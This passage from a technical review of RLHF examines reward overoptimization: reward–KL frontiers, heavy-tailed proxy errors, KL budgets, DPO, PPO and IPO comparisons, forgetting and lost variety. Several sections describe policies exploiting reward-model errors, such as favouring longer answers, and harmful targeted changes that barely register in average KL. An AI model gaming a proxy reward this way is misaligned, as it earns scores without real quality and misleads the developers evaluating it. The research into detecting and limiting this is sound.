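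If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed but the gold reward is not, the gold reward barely changes. The square-root bound limits the rise in a sub-Gaussian gold reward to at most 0.05 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 0.001 nats. On a plot of proxy reward against KL, this policy would be far above every ordinary checkpoint and almost directly above the reference model, so a limit on KL would not exclude it.

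The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training may never find one. The reward models tested in *Catastrophic Goodhart* also seem to have light tails. The rewards that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly Gaussian. Its rewards for random tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences didn't find a way to gain much reward at low KL. A policy that produced the search's best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

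These tests examined the tail of the whole reward rather than of the error, and they covered a tiny share of possible responses. Still, they make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for ordinary overoptimization in models like these. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes the decline in Gao's experiments to dependence between error and quality, but says OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. The catastrophic case cannot occur if the reward has a maximum, though clipping the reward to impose one can introduce errors if some responses deserve very large rewards.

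### How much KL can the preference data support?

A proxy trained on more comparisons should be safe to optimise for longer. Aouad and colleagues derive how the possible gain depends on both the number of comparisons, $M$, and the KL budget, $K$:

$$\text{gold gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first term in the minimum is the square-root bound from the ideal frontier. The second comes from the data, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. On average, at most $2pM$ of these are suitable answers to a new prompt, where $p$ is the probability that a response is suitable. The data provide no information about other responses, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of $2pM$ Gaussian rewards grows with $\sqrt{\log(2pM)}$.

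The derivation makes strong assumptions. It treats the gold reward of each response as an independent Gaussian, so comparing two responses gives no information about similar ones. It also requires that the choice of which pairs to compare not depend on their rewards or on the new prompt. Under these assumptions, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a proxy whose gain is within a constant factor of the bound, even with noisy preferences.

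They conclude that the KL budget should grow like $\log M$. With a smaller budget, the policy doesn't make full use of the data, and with a larger one it risks overoptimization. The table shows the second term for $p = 0.01$.

| Comparisons | Useful KL (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.9σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |

Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats of KL. In practice nobody knows $p$, so the formula can help in deciding how much to raise an existing KL limit after collecting more data, but not in setting the first one. The bound also levels off at high $K$ instead of falling, so it limits what any policy could gain from the data but doesn't predict how far gold reward drops after its peak when the proxy is flawed.

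To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in that peak across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one in $M$.

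A line in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and was slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, because $\log M$ plotted against $\sqrt{\log M}$ deviates from a straight line by at most about 4% of its total rise. Statistical tests did favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ with the larger proxies and noiseless labels. The experiment is strong evidence that returns to more data diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the exact law.

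This evidence also supports the advice about $K$ only indirectly, because the fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. The tests used best-of-n and reweighted samples from the reference model, without training a policy. A policy trained with RL usually needs more KL for the same gain, so its peak could come well beyond $\log M$ nats.

New comparisons can also be collected during training, from the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues use their RL formula to estimate the benefit of splitting a run into $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model:

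$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

In the earlier example, two rounds would double the peak gold reward to 3.59 and move the peak from 20 to 80 nats. This estimate assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that √KL adds across rounds. The researchers did not test the estimate, and they expect it to fail with too many rounds.

### Looking for the peak without a gold reward

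Most developers have no gold reward model, and training statistics are a poor substitute for one. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between a DPO policy's win rate and how accurately its implicit reward ranked preference pairs.

Checking the policy with a held-out reward model takes the fewest resources. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then optimised policies against one model and scored them with the other. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out score levels off or falls, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the first model. The researchers found that the training score became less reliable as it rose, and that larger reward models were more robust.

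The two models can share errors, though. If both overrate long answers, both scores will rise as answers get longer. The held-out score may then peak later than human preference does, or not at all, so a developer should treat the KL at its peak as an upper limit rather than a target.

**Human comparisons at several KL values** test gold reward directly. The Anthropic researchers describe comparing checkpoints from throughout training, including the initial policy, as the rigorous method. The checkpoints should be far apart in KL because gold reward changes little near its peak. In the earlier RL example, gold reward is 0.13 higher at 20 nats than at 40. If human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula for gold reward, people would prefer the 20-nat checkpoint's responses only 53% of the time, and a test would need about 2,500 comparisons to have a 90% chance of detecting that preference.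 They would prefer the same checkpoint to the one at 80 nats 67% of the time, so about 100 comparisons would be enough. A developer could start with checkpoints at 5, 20 and 80 nats, then add more around the best one if the remaining difference is worth the cost.

**Length checks** test for one common kind of exploitation. A developer can plot average response length against KL and ask judges to compare responses of similar length. If a later checkpoint wins only when its responses are longer, its extra reward may come mostly from length. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length alone predicted the log ratio between the policy and the reference model most accurately for the smallest models and at low KL, so this problem can appear well before the peak. Stable lengths don't rule out overoptimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, win rate still rose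 and then fell as KL increased, and the decline may have been worse.

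## When does one method have a better frontier than another?

One method has a better frontier than another if its policies get more reward at every KL that both methods can reach. No method can exceed the ideal frontier on the reward that training optimises, so a better method gets closer to it. A method can also do better on gold reward by learning more accurately what people want from the same preference data. Published comparisons often mix these advantages with differences in tuning or in what the axes show.

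### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues wrote in the DPO paper that DPO's trade-off between reward and KL "strictly dominates" PPO's on the film-review task. They sampled four continuations from a fine-tuned GPT-2 model for each of 25,000 prompts of two to eight tokens. They then ranked each set of four with the sentiment classifier that defined the true reward, which gave 150,000 pairs. DPO trained directly on these pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on them.

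The axes suit the claim because the vertical axis showed the true reward, so neither method could gain by exploiting a proxy, and the horizontal axis showed whole-response KL from a shared reference model. But each method had only four runs, with β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and target KLs from 3 to 12 for PPO. Each run used a different setting, so the plot can't separate the effect of a setting from random variation between seeds.

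DPO also beat a version of PPO trained on the true reward. A perfect optimiser with that reward would reach the ideal frontier, which no DPO policy can exceed. If a DPO policy had more reward at the same KL, this version of PPO must have optimised imperfectly. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the shortfall came from the PPO algorithm and how much from its settings. The researchers had already improved on an off-the-shelf version by normalising rewards and further tuning hyperparameters, and more tuning might have narrowed the gap again.

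Both methods also learned from error-free labels, whereas people often disagree. In the paper's study of Reddit summaries, people agreed with each other on only 65% of comparisons between DPO and PPO. They preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 64% if the 272 responses were independent. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when they didn't. The paper doesn't report KL values with these win rates, so we can't tell from them whether DPO's better frontier extends to summarisation.

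### Online against offline training

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using the same loss, IPO, which moves the gap between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses toward a fixed target. Offline training used response pairs from a fixed dataset. In online training, the current policy generated two new responses to each prompt, and a proxy preference model labeled one as preferred.

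The experiment used four datasets: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. A preference model with 11 billion parameters supplied the gold judgements and relabelled all the training pairs. The policies and proxy models had 770 million parameters in the main experiment. The vertical axis was the gold win rate against a fixed, strong policy, measured on 2,048 prompts with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The researchers estimated KL from one response to each of 256 prompts, so a checkpoint's horizontal position is less certain.

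Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. If the methods were equally good, one of them would still lead on all four datasets about one time in eight, so a lead on all four is weak evidence by itself. The size of the gaps matters more, and Tang and colleagues describe the overall difference as statistically significant.

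The tuning makes the result more convincing. Online training used a single configuration, which earlier work had tuned extensively for summarisation but not for the other datasets. For offline training, the researchers pooled runs over three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, up to 18 combinations in all. Trying more configurations gives a method an advantage when frontiers are compared, but offline training still had the worse frontier.

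The online procedure also had an extra component, a separate network that served as its preference model. That network reached 70% to 90% accuracy on the training pairs, while offline policies used as classifiers peaked at about 70%. The advantage therefore comes from the whole online procedure, though Tang and colleagues found that an offline policy's accuracy as a classifier was only weakly related to its win rate.

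They tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Online training might do better because it sees a wider range of responses, so they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them. This barely helped, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Training offline on responses from the final online policy didn't help either, even though those responses were much better. The gap shrank slowly as policies got larger, but it was still there at 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Offline training did better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, which made the data resemble what the policy would write at the start of training.

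The result also depended on the loss. With a loss that only trains the model to imitate the preferred response in each pair, online training still led on the other datasets tested, but offline training was as good on the Chatbot Arena data and slightly better at high KL. The evidence supports a general advantage for online training with IPO, but doesn't show that online training is always better.

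It also doesn't settle whether DPO or PPO is better, because neither method used PPO. Tang and colleagues chose IPO partly because PPO has no obvious offline version. They mention concurrent work, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024), which focused on improving PPO's implementation and also found that sampling from the current policy was important.

### Can reweighting the data close the gap?

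*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) attributes the advantage of online methods to how these losses restrain drift. Near the reference model, an offline loss acts partly like a penalty on the squared gap between log ratios. This penalty pushes in the same direction as a KL penalty when the response pairs come from the current policy, but with a fixed dataset it restrains only the responses in the data, so the policy can drift toward others.

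Their method multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The weight makes the average over the dataset match the average over the current policy's own pairs, provided the reference model produced the data and can produce everything the policy does. A few huge weights could dominate training, so the method also caps $w$. (The paper's formula uses a maximum where a cap requires a minimum.)

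As the policy moves away from the data, most weights shrink. If both responses in a pair have become $e^3$ (about 20) times less probable than under the reference model, the pair's weight is $e^{-6}$, so it has about 1/400 of its original influence. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping.

The reweighting method was tested with DPO on summarisation, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, three seeds and a gold reward model. With a β of 0.01, ordinary DPO and most of the other offline methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. The reweighted version settled at a KL of about 30 nats (a √KL of about 5.5) and had a higher win rate. However, the frontier plot compares policies after two passes through the data, when some of the competing runs were well past their peaks. A developer using ordinary DPO could have kept an earlier checkpoint, so a fairer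 frontier would include earlier checkpoints and show whether reweighting gives more gold reward at the same KL.

The experiment supports the claim that reweighting makes offline training less likely to overoptimize when β is small. It doesn't show how much of the online advantage reweighting recovers, because all the competing methods were offline.

### Match methods on KL instead of β

Two methods can have the same frontier and still give very different policies at the same β. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, which the reference model gives equal probability, and people prefer A 75% of the time. Let ρ be the log ratio of A minus the log ratio of B. Averaged over people's choices, DPO's loss is lowest when

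$$\beta\rho = \log\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 1.10$$

IPO's loss is $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$ when A wins and $(\beta\rho + 1)^2$ when B wins, so its average is lowest when

$$\beta\rho = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$$

With a β of 1, DPO gives A a probability of 0.75 at a KL of 0.13 nats. IPO gives it 0.62 at 0.03 nats, less than a quarter of the KL. Raising DPO's β to 2.2 would produce the IPO policy. With only two responses, both methods produce policies on the same curve, and β determines where on the curve each policy falls.

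No fixed conversion exists between DPO's β and IPO's. If people preferred A 99% of the time, DPO would need a β of 4.7 to match IPO with a β of 1. If they always preferred A, the gap would grow toward infinity under DPO at any β, but would stop at $1/\beta$ under IPO.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, found a similar pattern in language models. They treated DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family of methods whose loss is a convex function of βρ, and added three new members. On a summarisation task with an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model, they trained each variant at a range of β values and two learning rates, and evaluated checkpoints every 2,000 steps up to 20,000.

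The six variants had similar curves of gold win rate against KL, with peaks of similar height at similar KLs, but their best values of β differed. The two variants based on a squared loss peaked at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. (For DPO, the paper gives a best β of about 1 in one passage and implies about 10 in another.) Comparing the variants at the same β could therefore have shown a clear winner even though their frontiers were nearly identical.

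The squared-loss variants need a smaller β because their losses restrain the gap more strongly. For small gaps, the relative strength of the restraint is $|f''(0)/f'(0)|\,\beta$, where $f$ is the loss as a function of βρ. The ratio is 1 for IPO and 1/2 for DPO, so DPO needs about twice the β for the same restraint. This approximation can't explain the whole difference. An exponential loss also has a ratio of 1, but at large β its KL was closer to DPO's than to IPO's, because at larger gaps the exponential loss keeps widening the gap, while IPO's loss narrows it.

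Comparing methods at a single fixed β can be misleading. In the importance-sampling experiment, reweighted DPO used much less KL than the other offline methods at a β of 0.01 but more at 0.1.

The same problem affects part of the comparison between PPO and Brown and colleagues' KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ). Their frontier plot has KL from the SFT model on the horizontal axis, so it compares policies at equal drift. But GPT-4o mini judged responses from policies with equal KL coefficients. If KLQ drifted further at a given coefficient, some of its higher win rate could have come from the extra drift. Plotting win rates against each policy's KL would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of drift.

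That experiment used default settings that other developers had optimised for PPO, and the two algorithms took almost exactly the same time to train. If anything, the tuning favoured PPO, so KLQ's similar frontier is a respectable result. Training noise could still hide a real difference in either direction, so the result doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. The vertical axis plotted reward from the model used in training, so a difference in gold reward might not appear on it.

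### Two KLs on one axis

The horizontal axis has to show the same quantity for every method. This takes particular care with DAR, the method from *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, because its penalty averages KL from the initial model $\pi_0$ with KL from the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

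The second KL stays small when updates are small, so the average is close to α times the drift from the initial model. Plotting this average on the KL axis for DAR alone would move its points to the left.

Suppose DAR and its competitor both gain $0.5\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ in reward, with KL measured from the initial model. With an α of 0.5, a DAR policy that has drifted 10 nats would appear at about 5 nats with a gain of 1.58. The competitor's gain at 5 nats is 1.12, so DAR would look 41% better even though their frontiers are identical. The apparent lead would also grow with KL, from 0.46 at a plotted KL of 5 nats to 0.65 at 10. A plot can support a claim about DAR's frontier only if it shows KL from the initial model for every method.

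The combined penalty also changes the meaning of β. The paper derives the best policy for a single update, which is proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\,e^{A/\beta}$, where the advantage $A$ is the reward minus the current policy's average reward for that prompt. If the current policy has the tilted form $\pi_0\,e^{\lambda_t r}$, apart from rescaling, then the next one has the same form with

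$$\lambda_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\lambda_t + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Repeated updates converge to $\lambda = 1/(\alpha\beta)$. With perfect optimisation, the combined penalty therefore leads to the same policy as an ordinary KL penalty with coefficient αβ. If α and β are both 0.5 and the reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the final KL divergence is 8 nats, compared with 2 nats for an ordinary penalty with the same β.

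According to the paper, the combined penalty lets a policy reach high-reward regions that standard PPO can't. Both penalties have their optimum on the same ideal frontier, so this calculation suggests that any advantage has to come from better optimisation during training. Two PPO variants with the combined penalty beat standard PPO in 59% and 60% of comparisons on 1,000 test prompts, judged by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Those win rates are good evidence that the policies were better, but they don't measure how far each one drifted from the reference model.

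### Is KL a fair common budget?

Gao and colleagues found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar reward, and concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, used KL as a common budget when comparing online and offline methods. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because KL can be a good measure of drift even if it doesn't measure optimisation well.

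Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with reward. Suppose the reference model starts half its responses with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the reward model scores both the same. A policy that always starts with "Sure" has a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats, without having optimised anything. Ten independent habits of this kind add 6.9 nats. If the policy also matched the reward gain of best-of-16, which needs only 1.84 nats, its total KL could be 8.8 nats. Judged by KL, it would appear to have optimised the reward nearly five times as much as best-of-16.

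The gain in proxy reward is a better horizontal axis for questions about overoptimization, because it shows how much gold reward each method obtains for the same proxy gain. When Gao and colleagues compared RL with best-of-n this way, the two methods looked much more similar than they did on a KL axis.

Tang and colleagues compared algorithms and settings by KL from the SFT model, which has the same definition for every policy, however it was trained. Training steps wouldn't have worked, because a step can be much larger in one run than in another. They also chose not to use compute, because it would have counted against online training, which has to generate new responses and train a preference model. Their result supports the claim that online training gains more gold reward for the same drift, but it doesn't show that online and offline training optimised equally hard at each KL.

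| Question | Suitable horizontal axis |
|---|---|
| How much drift did the reward cost? | KL from a shared reference model |
| How well does gold reward hold up under pressure on the proxy? | Gain in proxy reward |
| Which method is cheaper? | Compute for training and for generating responses |

Comparing methods by KL can favour a different method than comparing them by the compute needed to generate a response. Best-of-16 has low KL and needs no training, but it generates 16 responses to every prompt, while a PPO policy generates one. The DPO paper used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO in its dialogue experiment, after the researchers found no prompt or sampling temperature at which a public PPO model outperformed the pretrained Pythia-2.8B model. This substitution may be reasonable for comparing win rates, but it would be misleading on a reward–KL plot, because best-of-128 has a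 KL of at most 3.9 nats and a PPO policy with the same reward would probably have drifted much further.

Tang and colleagues also caution that the KLs of their different-sized policies are not comparable, because each size started from its own SFT model.

### When the claim holds

The comparisons discussed above have different strengths.

| Comparison | Reward on the vertical axis | Tuning | Repetition |
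|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and PPO, Rafailov and colleagues | True reward | Four settings each, plus extra tuning of PPO | One run per setting |
| Online and offline IPO, Tang and colleagues | Gold preference model | One setting online, up to 18 offline | Four datasets |
| Reweighted and ordinary DPO, Nguyen and colleagues | Gold reward model | Several β values, plus a cap on the weights | Three seeds |
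| KLQ and PPO, Brown and colleagues | Proxy reward | Defaults chosen for PPO | Several KL coefficients, few repeats |

The online–offline comparison is the most convincing of these because it used gold reward and gave the losing method more attempts. But its models were small by current standards, and the same preference model evaluated every policy on a given dataset.

The choice of judge can change how methods rank. Nguyen and colleagues also trained on Anthropic's dialogue data and scored the results with both a reward model and GPT-4. With the reward model as judge, DPO with a length penalty had an 83.9% win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, the second highest of five methods. With GPT-4, its win rate was 58.0%, the lowest. Reweighted DPO came first with both judges, which is more convincing than a lead with only one. With GPT-4, it led ordinary DPO by 2.9 percentage points,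 with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 5 points based on the three seeds. However, the win rates again compare the methods at the same β (0.05) rather than at the same KL.

To tune two methods equally, a researcher can give each the same number of runs and the same compute, counting exploratory runs. The researcher should search a separate range of β for each method, since a range that includes the best setting for one may miss it for the other. Runs used to tune a method's extra settings, such as the cap on importance weights, should count toward that method's total.

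We can say one method has a better frontier than another when its curve stays higher across the whole range of KL that both reached, by more than the variation between seeds. The claim applies only within that shared range, which is 5 to 12 nats if one method's runs cover 3 to 12 and the other's cover 5 to 40. The reward should be gold reward, or at least come from a judge that neither method trained on.

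### Reporting curves that cross

When two curves cross, neither method is better overall. A report should give the difference in reward at several KL limits, chosen before looking at the results. In this invented example, each entry is the highest gold reward a run reached within the limit, averaged over several runs of the method.

| KL limit (nats) | Method X | Method Y | X minus Y | 95% interval |
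|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.15 | +0.05 to +0.25 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.15 | +0.05 | −0.05 to +0.15 |
| 12 | 1.32 | 1.40 | −0.08 | −0.18 to +0.02 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.55 | −0.20 | −0.30 to −0.10 |

X is better at 4 nats and Y is better at 16. Linear interpolation between the differences at 8 and 12 nats gives a crossing at about 9.5 nats, but the intervals are too wide to locate it that precisely. X therefore suits a tight KL limit and Y a loose one, but choosing between them at 8 or 12 nats would require more runs.

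An average over the four limits would favour Y by 0.02 and hide the pattern. Without the 16-nat limit, the average would favour X by 0.04. Because the result depends on the range, a researcher who reports an average should justify the range by how much drift developers would accept in practice.

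## Does low KL mean the model has changed little in ways that matter?

Comparing methods at equal KL treats every nat of drift as equally harmful. Developers keep KL low because they hope this will preserve the model's abilities, fluency and variety, and keep its responses in the range where the reward model is reliable, but KL measures none of these directly.

### What a KL limit rules out

A KL limit restricts how often a policy can do things the reference model rarely does. Suppose the reference model answers English prompts in French once in 10,000 responses. A policy that always answers in French, and otherwise writes as the reference model would in French, has a KL of log(10,000), or 9.2 nats, however long the answers are. In general, a policy that always shows a behaviour the reference model shows with probability $p$ has a KL of at least $\log(1/p)$ nats. Under a limit of 10 nats,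 a policy could always show any one behaviour that appears in at least 1 in 22,000 of the reference model's responses.

A good reference model probably produces gibberish less often than that, so a limit of 10 nats somewhat protects fluency. It does less to prevent changes in language, tone or willingness to refuse, because the reference model's responses already vary in these ways.

A harmful change can also add very little KL. Gao and colleagues argue that a small, targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour, just as some drift has no effect on reward. Suppose a policy always gives a bad answer on 1 prompt in 1,000, and the reference model gives that answer to the same prompt with probability 0.001. The KL on that prompt is log(1,000), or 6.9 nats. If nothing else has changed, the average KL across prompts is only 0.007 nats, and the checkpoint appears at almost the same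 point as the reference model on a reward–KL plot.

The spread over prompts is more informative than the average. The standard deviation here is 0.22 nats, about 30 times the average, and the maximum is 6.9. A report should therefore give the spread and the largest values along with the average KL. Even then, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing every affected prompt. And if the policy has drifted 10 nats on ordinary prompts, a prompt at 6.9 nats won't stand out, so someone has to read the responses.

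KL is also an indirect guide to the reward model's reliability, because it measures drift from the reference model, not from the reward model's training data. If that data consists of human comparisons between another model's responses, the reward model could be unreliable even at zero KL. KL works better as a warning within one setup, since a KL limit that is safe for one method or reward model may be wrong for another.

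### Does KL predict forgetting?

Training on a new task can damage a model's earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that KL predicts how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models forgot much less than the supervised ones.

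They measured KL on prompts from the new task rather than the old tasks, and in the opposite direction from the RLHF objective. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 71% of the variance in the language models' forgetting. The 96% that Lambert quotes comes from a toy experiment, in which a small network learned to tell odd digits from even and forgot how to classify clothing. In that experiment, KL in the RLHF direction explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%.

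The toy experiment also tested whether KL does more than correlate with forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would require the least KL, then used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with RL. They conclude that RL forgets less because it learns from the policy's own responses, which keeps the policy close to the original model. For a pass/fail reward, they prove that under certain conditions RL converges to the always-passing policy with the lowest KL, measured in the direction RLHF uses. This policy is the endpoint of the ideal frontier for such a reward if the model can represent it.

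Later experiments found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on supplied answers and on the model's own correct answers. It estimates KL from 100 examples, in the same direction as *RL's Razor*. GRPO always had the lowest KL and the least forgetting, but across all 18 models the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so KL explained 27% of the variance.

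| Model | Training | KL | Drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Own correct answers, knowledge questions | 3.0 | 14.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Own correct answers, instruction following | 52.4 | 6.9% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Supplied answers, instruction following | 61.1 | 26.2% |
| Llama, 1 billion | GRPO, arithmetic puzzles | 70.6 | −0.6% |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same model and task. Their KLs are similar, but forgetting is almost four times as high in one as in the other.

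In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a paper on learning new facts from documents, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Each correlation covers only six models, so even 0.54 could easily be due to chance. All four correlations were positive for the dataset that caused more forgetting, and three of the four were negative for the other. These results don't refute *RL's Razor*, but they are a reason not to choose between two checkpoints by KL alone.

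The same KL can also harm some models more than others. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes models trained for safety with GRPO and then fine-tuned on maths problems. Their safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL from the safety-trained model grew, but larger models lost less.

### Measuring KL where the abilities are

KL on new-task prompts can predict forgetting only if changes on those prompts come with changes elsewhere. Measuring KL on prompts from earlier tasks is more direct. If the model's predictions on those prompts haven't changed, its performance on those tasks can't have changed either. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) uses this idea in training. A frozen copy of the model generates examples of the earlier tasks, and the new model learns to keep its predictions on them steady. In some experiments, this preserved earlier abilities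 completely. But a general-purpose model has far more abilities than anyone can list, so it is difficult to generate examples that cover them all.

Lambert describes a related method used to train InstructGPT. To reverse losses on public benchmarks, its developers added a term to the RL objective that rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text well.

A KL penalty on the new task is less dependable. In the document-learning experiments, a penalty with β = 0.1 kept a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's maths score at 36.2, close to its original 37.2, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 23.9. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's instruction-following score fell further with the penalty (from 85.3 to 64.9) than without it (to 68.1). *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the best results from combining a KL penalty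 with replay, which mixes in data resembling the earlier training data. With β = 0.001, this combination learned the new task as well as standard fine-tuning, with less than a seventh of the forgetting.

### Variety is cheap to lose

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps some probability on every response the reference model can produce, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. But the probability it keeps on a response can be tiny. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one has 0.5 more reward. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the worse response only 0.7% of the time.

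A policy can also lose much of its variety at a low KL. If the reference model uses five styles equally often, a policy that uses only one has a KL of log 5, or 1.61 nats. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a model that could solve database problems in five styles. After GRPO with a KL penalty in the usual direction, the model gave most of its answers in one style. A penalty in the opposite direction preserved much more of the variety.

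The usual KL penalty does almost nothing to stop an already rare style from disappearing. Suppose the policy uses its favourite style 99% of the time and splits the other 1% equally among the rest. Its KL is 1.54 nats in the usual direction and 3.19 in the opposite one. Cutting the other styles' combined share from 1% to 0.01% adds only 0.07 nats in the usual direction but 3.7 in the opposite one.

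The reference model may itself have lost variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt varied in meaning, across 15 tasks and different versions of Olmo 3. The table shows the change from each training stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL without a KL penalty | Variety left |
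|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL only) | | | −7 | 93% |

A reward–KL plot that uses the SFT model as its reference would put the Think model at zero KL after it had lost 62% of its variety. The RL stages changed average variety little, even without a KL penalty. There were exceptions, such as a set of school maths problems on which RL removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety from the Instruct model. Karouzos and colleagues had no matching runs with a penalty, so their results don't show how much variety a penalty would have preserved.

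Some loss of variety is welcome, because removing wrong answers also reduces variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured variety among correct answers alone. By this measure, only 38% of the decline remained on one coding benchmark, compared with 83% on a test of instruction following.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward. A KL penalty counteracts that pressure without removing it, and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that rare successes count for more.

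### When the reference model moves

In some methods, the reference model changes during training. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) do this with DPO and two similar losses, and call the approach "trust region". A soft update moves the reference model's weights a fraction of the way toward the policy's at every step. A hard update copies the policy into the reference model at fixed intervals. They suggest that ordinary DPO can get stuck lowering the probability of good responses as its loss flattens, and that updating the reference model restores the loss's curvature.

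Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this on dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, measuring KL from the original SFT model for every method. GPT-4 scored responses to 150 provocative prompts on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. They report that all methods scored similarly at low KL. At higher KL, the methods with a moving reference model scored better than the original methods at the same KL. Their best scores were also higher, but came at a larger KL.

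This is evidence of a better frontier for that model, as measured by one judge. The advantage may not hold at every model size. In direct comparisons with DPO on dialogue, the soft version won 42% and lost 32% at 2.8 billion parameters, but won 35% and lost 41% at 6.9 billion.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends moving the reference model because the penalty from a fixed one grows until it prevents further improvement. But the penalty is meant to limit total drift, and moving the reference model removes that limit. Suppose the reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.5. Training to the optimum produces a KL of 2 nats. If the developer trains for three such stages, using the policy from each stage as the reference model for the next, the logged KL is 2 nats at the end of every stage, but the final policy is 18 nats from the original model.

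With perfect optimisation, refreshing the reference model is equivalent to lowering β, because a fixed reference with a third of the β would lead to the same policy. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that lowering β alone did not match their results, which suggests that the benefit comes from how real training falls short of the optimum. Either way, a reward–KL plot still needs to show KL from the original model.

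### Should training keep the KL penalty?

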